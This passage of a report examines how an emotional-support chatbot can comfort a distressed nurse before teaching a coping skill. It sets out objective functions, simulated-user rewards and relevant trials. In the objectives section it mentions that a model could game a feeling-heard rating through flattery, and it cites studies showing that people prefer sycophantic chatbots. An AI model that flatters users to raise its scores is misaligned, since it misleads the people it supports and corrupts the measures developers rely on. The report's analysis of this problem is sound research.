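For each phrase that counsellors used, the researchers represented the messages before and after it as points in a mathematical space, and calculated how widely each set was spread around its centre. The phrase's orientation is one spread minus the other:

*orientation = spread of the messages before it − spread of the replies after it*

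A positive number means the phrase points forwards, and a negative number means it points backwards. Counsellors often do both in one message, so each message gets two scores, one for its most backward sentence and one for its most forward sentence.

About two-thirds of the counsellors' sentences referred back to what had already been said. Messages became more forward-looking during conversations, as the training recommends. Counsellors moved the conversation forward sooner when someone might be suicidal, because they had to ask about that at once.

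Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil then compared orientation with results in 234,433 conversations. Counselors looked back more in conversations that people rated as helpful than in those they rated as unhelpful. In the longest conversations, however, counselors pushed forwards less, as if the conversation had stalled, and also did less to address what the person had said. The service's staff suggested that people who don't feel heard keep returning to the same concern, so hurrying someone can make a conversation longer.

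These are correlations, although the pattern held when the researchers compared counsellors instead of individual conversations. Only 26% of people answered whether the conversation was helpful, and 89% of those said yes. Ratings given straight after a conversation also tend to favour comfort. The results still suggest a sensible default for a chatbot: focus more on what the person has said than on next steps, and move towards next steps gradually.

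They also suggest signs of poor timing. The chatbot has probably started teaching a skill too soon if the nurse returns to the same moment just after a suggestion. It may have waited too long if she tells the story a third time without adding anything new.

### One night's conversation

Here is how several of these methods might work together on the first night, starting from the nurse's message about the handover.

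The chatbot replies, "He blamed you in front of the whole team, and you had no chance to answer. No wonder it's still going round. Which part keeps coming back?" This reply comforts her and asks one question. The chatbot doesn't say whether the supervisor wants her gone, because it has no information about that.

"Nobody would look at me," she writes. "And I'm back in tomorrow. I'm just lying here watching it over and over."

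The chatbot then mistakes "tomorrow" for a sign that she is ready to look ahead, and writes, "That's a horrible thing to lie awake with. There's a short exercise for scenes that replay. Would you like to try it?" The chatbot politely asks permission, but she has sent only two messages, and it still isn't clear what hurts most.

"God, no," she writes. "I don't need homework. I feel like an idiot."

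The chatbot drops the exercise instead of explaining that it takes only two minutes. It writes, "No exercise, then. You felt like an idiot, with everyone listening. What would you have said to him, if you could?" The repair is only three words long because a long apology would leave her looking after the chatbot's feelings. Her refusal revealed that she is ashamed as well as worried, and the rest of the message responds to that.

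She has an answer ready. "That pharmacy sent it up late! It wasn't even my fault. I keep telling myself nobody will remember by summer, but how do I walk in there tomorrow?"

She has now brought up the future herself, asked for advice, and mentioned something she already does to cope. The chatbot writes, "So you had a good answer, and you froze. A lot of people do when a boss goes for them in public. You could tell him about the pharmacy tomorrow, away from the others. And can I ask about the summer thing? If you think of yourself a year from now, how does tonight look?"

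The reply first answers her question, then turns her own thought into a question and extends it further into the future. At that hour, one message should contain about two ideas at most.

"I'll probably be on another ward," she writes after a minute. "Still think he's a prat, though."

"You can think both," the chatbot replies. "You can ask yourself how this will look in a year, too. If the scene starts up again on the bus tomorrow, you could try that before you open this chat. I hope you get some sleep."

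This last message turns guided reappraisal into teaching. The chatbot doesn't try to talk her out of her opinion of the supervisor. If she had answered "in a year he'll have got rid of me", the question would have failed, and the chatbot should have dropped it and gone back to listening.

### Withdrawing the help

One question on one night teaches very little. The table shows how the chatbot might gradually reduce its help over the next few weeks. During that time, the nurse also agrees to learn the two columns.

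| When | What the nurse does | What the chatbot supplies |
|---|---|---|
| The next night | Says she forgot about the question | The question again, in full |
| Saturday afternoon | Agrees to learn the two columns | A worked example, a line to practise on, and feedback |
| Tuesday, after a bad shift | Wants to try the columns | A reminder of what goes on each side |
| The following week | Says the scene is replaying again | Only the name: "Two columns?" |
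| Two weeks later | Says she filled them in on the bus | No prompt, just interest in how it went |

The chatbot should gradually reduce its help based on what the user does rather than on a fixed schedule. If she gets stuck after a terrible week, it can go back to a full example without treating that as a failure.

As the nurse learns to cope on her own, the chatbot should withdraw its instruction but not its warmth. If it became less warm as she became more capable, she'd have a good reason to stay helpless. It should be at least as warm on the night she reports managing alone as it was on the first night.

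There is some evidence that another person's help can still have an effect later, when one is alone. In *Social facilitation of emotion regulation*, Sahi (2023) had people look at distressing pictures. They reinterpreted some of the pictures themselves and listened to a friend's reinterpretation of others. In one version, with 60 pairs of friends, people saw the pictures again the next day without any help. They were less upset by the pictures their friend had reinterpreted than by those they had reinterpreted alone.

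The advantage over working alone came from the pairs of women. Participants saw the same pictures on both days, so the experiment shows that a friend's view of an event can stay with someone, but not that anyone learned to reinterpret a new event.

Sahi found that a friend's scripted reinterpretation also helped more in the moment than one people came up with themselves, even though independent readers judged the two about equally good. So the first time the nurse fills in the columns alone, the exercise may help her less than a reframe from the chatbot would have. The chatbot should tell her this in advance, or she may conclude that she is bad at the exercise and go back to having it done for her.

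Research on chatbots and robots is still limited here. The robot that Laban and colleagues tested gave students the same kind of help in the fifth session as in the first, so the study can't show how the students would have managed with less help.

### When validation becomes a preface

One objection is that putting comfort first only delays the dismissal. If the chatbot validates the nurse before every lesson, she may work out within a week that sympathy means an exercise is coming, just as most people have waited for the "but" after a manager's kind words. The sympathy would then stop comforting her and could even make her brace herself.

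The evidence for comforting first doesn't show how people respond once it becomes a habit. Feng's students read one conversation each, and the workers in Li and Shih's experiment talked to the chatbot only once, so nobody had time to notice a pattern. Even in that one conversation, only 61.7% of those who received validation recognised it when asked afterwards. Severen and colleagues' finding that good comforting makes advice seem more polite could support either side, since it may show that people listen better once they feel understood, or that sympathy is an effective way to lower their resistance to advice.

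The objection is right when a chatbot comforts the nurse only to get her to accept a lesson. She would be entitled to resent that as a sales technique. The objection is much weaker when the chatbot would have comforted her anyway. If it validates her feelings on many nights and offers to teach her on only a few, she has no reason to connect the two.

Designers can also check whether the validation affects what follows. "That sounds really hard. One thing that can help is..." could introduce any lesson. In the conversation above, the chatbot responded to "I feel like an idiot" by dropping the exercise and asking a different question. *StageWell*'s scoring guide shows how hard it is to write a rule for this. It rewards acknowledging the user's emotion before giving advice, which would encourage stock prefaces like "That sounds really hard" if applied to every message, but it also penalises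 replies that sound stiff or template-like.

Validation can also come later in the conversation. Crisis counsellors keep affirming people's ideas while working on the problem with them. When the nurse moves "he wants me gone" to the other column, the chatbot can say that the thought must have been hard to write down. If she opens the app on Saturday and asks to go through the columns again, it can start without offering sympathy first.

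## Setting and testing an objective that includes both aims

A chatbot could be capable of all these methods and still seldom use them. Developers train a model by scoring its conversations and adjusting it towards whatever scores well, so they need a score that reflects both comforting people and helping them learn. Whether a chatbot can teach without making people feel dismissed therefore depends partly on what its developers count as a good result.

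Feeling heard, feeling relief and being able to cope without help cover most of what matters to the nurse. Developers can measure the first two the same night by asking her how well the chatbot understood her and how far her distress fell between her first message and her last. To measure the third, they have to contact her again some weeks later and see how she copes with a new problem on her own. They could reasonably measure her recovery from the handover too, but she could recover without learning anything.

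### A weighted sum or a floor

The simplest objective adds the three together:

*value = a × feeling heard + b × relief + c × unaided skill*

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* set how much of one outcome is worth giving up for another. This makes the developers' priorities explicit, but it also lets enough learning compensate for any amount of dismissal. If all the weights are 1, a conversation that lowers feeling heard from 8 to 3 and raises unaided skill by 6 counts as an improvement.

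The alternative is to set a minimum rating for feeling heard, say 6 out of 10, and let the chatbot pursue relief and unaided skill only while the rating stays above it. The chatbot could accept a slightly lower rating to teach a useful lesson, but it couldn't let the nurse's rating fall to 3, however much she learned.

The evidence on comfort fits a minimum score for feeling heard better than a weighted sum, because avoiding dismissal seemed to matter more than perfecting the comfort. If that holds for chatbots, going from 3 to 6 on feeling heard matters much more than going from 6 to 9, but a weighted sum counts both gains equally. A weighted sum also treats comfort and learning as separate, although people who resent a lesson seldom practise it.

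Any specific minimum rating is arbitrary, and some people never rate anything above 5, so the chatbot would never offer them a lesson. The minimum may have to depend on how each person usually answers. A model could also learn to meet it by flattery. If it agrees that her supervisor is a monster, her rating might rise to 9, and a clumsy lesson could then lower it by three points without taking it below the minimum. Praise would be less effective if she were asked whether anything in the conversation made her feel dismissed.

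The floor still seems the safer rule, provided it applies to each conversation and not to an average over all users. Developers can then use a weighted sum to choose among the options that meet the floor.

### When a lesson is worth offering

Whether to offer the nurse a particular lesson depends on four things:

*expected gain = (chance she accepts × chance she later uses it alone × benefit if she does) − loss in feeling heard*

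The numbers in this example are invented. One point of value is what she gains from feeling heard for one evening by one more point on a ten-point scale. A skill she uses on her own is worth 20 points of value because it could help on many evenings. The lesson is the same each time.

| When the chatbot offers it | Chance she accepts | Chance she uses it alone | Benefit | Loss in feeling heard | Expected gain |
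|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second message | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20 | 2.0 | −1.2 |
| Later that night, once she feels understood | 0.5 | 0.3 | 20 | 0.5 | +2.5 |
| Saturday afternoon | 0.6 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.2 | +5.8 |
| Never | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |

The early lesson is worth 0.2 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.8 points, less than the 2 points she loses by feeling brushed off. Waiting until she feels understood raises both chances and reduces the loss.

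Saturday looks best if she opens the app that day. If the chance of that is 30%, waiting for Saturday has an expected value of 0.3 × 5.8, or about 1.7 points, which is less than the value of teaching her later that night. Waiting is better only if the chance is above about 43%.

Never teaching scores higher than the early lesson, and it can score higher than a well-timed one too. Suppose the nurse is moving to another ward in June, so the skill is worth only 3 points to her. The lesson later that night gains 0.5 × 0.3 × 3, or 0.45 points, but loses 0.5. Never teaching also scores higher if she would accept the lesson out of politeness and almost certainly not practise. With the original benefit of 20 points, the lesson is worth offering that night only if the chance that she uses the skill on her own is above 5%.

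The weighted sum and the floor give different results when the benefit is very large. If the skill were worth 60 points, the early lesson would have a net gain of 0.4 points, so the sum would rank it above never teaching. A floor of 6 would rule out the early lesson if it took her from 7 to 5. She would lose little from this, because the same lesson later that night would be worth 8.5 points. Someone who was going to leave after two messages and never come back would lose more.

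### Why ratings at the end of a chat favour comfort

A rating taken when the conversation ends includes the loss in feeling heard but none of the later benefit, because the nurse hasn't yet used the skill alone. With the invented numbers, the three lessons would score −2, −0.5 and −0.2, and never teaching would score 0. A model trained on such ratings would learn not to teach, even though two of the three lessons were worth having.

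The bias may be milder in practice, because some people enjoy a lesson and rate it well. But people can also prefer a chatbot that doesn't help them. In a study described by Stanford University (2026), users preferred agreeable chatbots even though these left them less empathetic and more convinced that they were right. Outside raters don't solve this problem, because those in Chi and colleagues' study missed many replies that simply took the user's side.

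People can feel better at the end of a chat, but that relief may not lead to lasting improvement. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that talking to a chatbot raised momentary well-being more than writing a journal did, especially when the subject was negative. It leaves open whether such conversations bring lasting change. In a month-long experiment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that an AI designed to seek a relationship with its users lifted their mood, but by less as the sessions went on. People who discussed emotional issues for the month ended with marginally worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A developer who looked only at mood after each session would have expected a clear gain.

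### Rewarding a simulated user's emotions

Some developers now train models on the emotions of simulated users. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, used a language model to play people in need of support, each with a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, the simulated user works out how the reply made it feel and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. The conversation lasts up to ten turns, and the reward is the final score divided by 100:

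*reward = emotion score at the end ÷ 100*

The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 500 such scenarios. Its score on a test with the same kind of simulated user rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the scores of the best commercial models of mid-2025. The share of conversations that ended with the user in a very bad state fell from 76% to 9%.

This reward has some advantages over rating single replies. It covers a whole conversation, so a model that dismisses the user at the start may need several turns to recover. The model also seems to learn something about timing. Early in training, advice lowered the simulated user's emotion score by about 4 points each time. By the end, in the best version, advice raised the score, though the model still rarely gave it. Praise and deeper empathy became much more common.

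But the reward doesn't measure anything after the last turn. In this report's terms, it measures relief, probably mixed with feeling heard, and gives unaided skill a weight of zero. Likewise, the training instructions told the model to improve a friend's mood or become closer to that friend. Wang and colleagues describe advice and problem analysis as low-effort shortcuts that the reward keeps the model from exploiting. That description fits six generic tips, but the reward would also give no extra credit for a good lesson in the two columns.

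The test also closely resembles the training. By default, the language model DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both, so part of the gain may come from learning what that model responds well to. When the researchers made the simulated users more reserved and harder to please, training worked less well. The best model then scored 66.4 on the ordinary test, and it did worse than the original version even with difficult users. Yang and colleagues, however, found that practice with difficult clients helped. The results probably differ because their model learned from finished conversations, while a model that learns by trial and error needs some successes to learn what works.

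A developer could extend the reward by giving the simulated user a second bad day without the chatbot and scoring how well it copes. This would give teaching some weight in the reward. But a simulated user can recall what it was taught if the text is still in its context, and it doesn't have to apply the skill while busy with something else, such as a shift handover. The score would mostly reflect one language model's predictions about what people would learn from another.

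### Can a language model judge the order?

Developers also use language models to grade conversations against a written guide. A rule such as "validate before problem-solving" looks easy to grade this way. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely such grades match those of three communication experts.

Their instructions to the model include a passage headed "Validating Before Problem-Solving". It gives the example of someone who feels exhausted and "running on empty", and a supporter who immediately asks what they have tried to recharge. But the experts and the models scored each element separately over a whole conversation and did not score the order. A supporter who gave advice in the first minute and validated in the last could therefore get the same marks as one who did the reverse.

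The most relevant scores come from 50 conversations in which people tried to support a simulated partner with a problem at work. The table gives weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Large disagreements count more than small ones.

| What they judged | Experts with one another | Gemini 2.5 Pro with experts | Crowdworkers with experts |
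|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Giving unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The researchers compared the model with the middle of the three expert ratings, which is steadier than any single rating, so the model could agree with the experts better than they agreed with one another. It was good at rating questions and advice, and fairly good at rating validation. In a supplementary comparison, its agreement was somewhat lower, at 0.55 for validation and 0.47 for advice.

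It was poor at recognising dismissal, which a floor depends on most, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better. Dismissal often lies in what a reply passes over, so it is harder to see in the text than a question or a piece of advice. For instance, the experts marked "Yea, we all wish things were different" as dismissive, but one crowdworker took it for validation. These models are now several generations old and newer ones may do better, so a developer should repeat the test before relying on one.

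Even a perfect imitation of the experts' ratings wouldn't measure whether someone felt heard. In another set of conversations, the people receiving replies rated how understood, validated and cared for they felt. Experts agreed little with those ratings (median kappa 0.11), while crowdworkers came closer (0.33). Kumar and colleagues point out that recipients mostly used the top of the scale, so the closer match may only mean that recipients and crowdworkers were both generous. Still, the practical conclusion is to ask the nurse whether she felt dismissed. A language model can do the more mechanical job of labeling each message for validation and teaching, and a program can then check which came first.

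### Do chatbots leave people with a skill?

Trials of mental health chatbots go back to Woebot, a scripted program that taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* summarises its 2017 trial, in which college students used it for two weeks. Their depression scores fell about 0.44 standard deviations more than those of students who only received information, while anxiety didn't differ between the groups. The result is encouraging because Woebot was designed to teach, but it comes from an earlier technology. The fall in depression also doesn't show that students learned the techniques. They might have improved because a friendly program checked on them every day.

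Therabot, a chatbot that generates its own replies, was tested in a trial in 2025. *The Digital Mirror* describes a month of treatment for 210 patients. According to *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, participants had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and those who used Therabot had fewer concerns about their weight after eight weeks than those on a waiting list. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists four weeks of daily use followed by four weeks of use on demand. People who felt better at eight weeks may therefore still have been turning to the chatbot when they needed it, which makes it hard to judge their skill without it.

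Quan and colleagues tested a companion called PAIR with 19 people for 14 days. PAIR asked about the person's situation, acknowledged the feeling and then suggested something to do. Across 1,093 sessions, people's mood rose by an average of about half a point on a nine-point scale, and by 1.3 points when it started low. They rated the guidance slightly more helpful in the second week.

The researchers sometimes asked in the evening whether people had tried an earlier suggestion. In 24 of the 44 answers, people said they had tried it with a good result, and in eight they said they hadn't tried it. One participant breathed deeply and drank warm water before an exam, and said it worked. These answers are an early hint of how often people act on such guidance after a chat, but they come from volunteers who knew that somebody would ask. The study had no comparison group and didn't test how people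 coped after the companion was gone. How often people used the companion didn't change reliably, but this is weak evidence about dependence because the researchers asked for daily check-ins.

The largest of these trials, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), tested whether people follow advice from a chatbot. It assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a problem with health, work or relationships or, in the control group, about their hobbies. On average, 75.6% of those who discussed a problem followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group, where the chatbot also gave suggestions. Amat-Lefort and colleagues cite this trial for their figure of up to 79%.

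Two to three weeks later, people who had discussed a problem were no better off than people who had discussed hobbies. Immediately after the chat, they had felt slightly worse. People who followed the advice reported more improvement than those who didn't, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to act on a suggestion are also ready to feel better. In the formula, a high chance of acceptance adds little if the benefit is small.

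A chatbot can apparently help people for longer than an evening. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, gave some of 254 adults a single chat designed to change how they saw a recent breakup. A week later, those who had the chat were less distressed about the breakup than people who had only completed a survey, and there were signs of a smaller advantage after a month. The improvement looks like recovery from one event rather than a learned skill.

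Two studies from November 2026 come closer to skill teaching. In *GenAI-DBT*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) assigned 45 students to learn mindfulness skills for 30 days from the same lessons, given as web pages, as web pages with a general chatbot, or in a version that added practice scenarios and feedback. Students who had the scenarios and feedback kept up their practice in 71% of weeks, compared with 53% for those with web pages alone and 42% for those with the general chatbot. However, changes in mindfulness and in difficulties managing emotions didn't differ significantly between the groups.

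Only 42 students finished the trial, so it could have missed any difference that wasn't very large. Its questionnaire on managing emotions, which students completed after the 30 days, comes as close as anything in these studies to measuring unaided skill. But students were rating how well they cope, which people can sincerely overrate or underrate. The practice scenarios tested students more directly, although the chatbot was there to correct them.

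Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MEM-STRESS*, compared two chatbots that each recommended skills from dialectical behaviour therapy to 30 people over four weeks. One also had data from a ring that tracked sleep and heart rate. Perceived stress fell by 14.2% with the ring and 3.6% without it, but the difference wasn't significant, and people had chosen their group by answering different advertisements. The chatbots picked from 48 skills to suit each day's problem. That may be good coaching, but it isn't designed to have people practise one skill until they can use it without a prompt.

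Most other trials also measure symptoms. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy chatbot with ChatGPT and with no chatbot, and measured depression, anxiety and well-being. Symptoms matter more to most people than any test of technique. But they can improve because the user has learned something, because the chatbot is still helping, or because something else has changed, such as a supervisor leaving. A developer who wants people to manage on their own needs to know which. No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have taken the chatbot away and tested how people coped with a new problem.

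### A trial that could decide the matter

Such a trial is feasible. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,400 US adults to four groups, three of which talked to differently behaved chatbots 12 times in three weeks. It also recorded how well people felt the AI understood them. A trial of the same size could compare four ways of supporting people who are upset about something in their own lives:

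1. Validation only. The chatbot listens and validates, and never teaches.
2. Teaching only. It goes straight to a lesson such as the two columns, politely but without comfort first.
3. Both in sequence. It comforts the person, and gives the same lesson in the same words once they feel understood.
4. Both on request. It comforts them, says once that a lesson is available, and teaches only those who ask.

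A trial with 350 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.21 standard deviations between two groups. That is about the size of the gain Li and Shih found from adding validation to reappraisal. A trial would need more people to have the same chance of detecting a smaller difference.

The first outcome would be whether participants felt dismissed. After each conversation, and again the next day, they would say whether anything in it had made them feel that their reaction was wrong or trivial. The delay gives them time to reconsider a chat that at first seemed merely efficient.

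Dropout would be the second. It shows whether people will put up with the teaching, but it can distort the other results. If people who hate lessons leave the teaching-only group, those who remain will look like excellent learners. The researchers should therefore pay people to attend the follow-up whether or not they kept using the chatbot, and should compare the groups as originally assigned. This matters just as much for the group that learns on request, because people who ask for a lesson are probably keener to learn than people who don't.

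The third outcome, unaided coping, is the hardest to measure. About a month after the last session, participants could describe something that had upset them that week and spend ten minutes dealing with it in writing, without the chatbot. Raters who didn't know the groups would score whether participants separated what happened from what they concluded, or found another way to see the problem. Participants would rate their distress before and after writing, and again two days later when they reread the account. For two weeks, researchers could also text participants to ask what they had done the last time something bothered them.

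*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) offers a model for this. It assessed trainee counsellors on their behaviour in a representative conversation, their confidence in their ability, and what they were trying to achieve. Scoring behaviour separately from confidence would be useful here too, since someone might feel very capable after using the nurse's chatbot and then freeze at the next handover.

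The trial would replace the invented numbers with measured ones. If people who received only validation coped on their own as well as people in the other groups, never teaching would be the right policy, at least for this kind of user and this lesson. If comforting first and then teaching produced as much unaided skill as teaching alone, and fewer people felt dismissed or dropped out, the case for comforting first would be much stronger. Teaching on request might produce less skill on average because few people ask, yet still be the better choice if hardly anyone felt dismissed. If teaching alone left people feeling most dismissed but also most able to cope, a weighted sum might recommend it while a floor would rule it out, and the developers would have to defend their choice.

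Comparing the sequence with teaching alone wouldn't fully separate the effect of timing from the effect of comfort, because only one of those groups receives comfort. The researchers could split the sequence group and give half of them the lesson first and the same comfort afterwards. With 175 people in each half, they could detect only differences of about 0.3 standard deviations or more, so they might want to recruit more people. They should also add a group with no chatbot, since distress about most events fades by itself.
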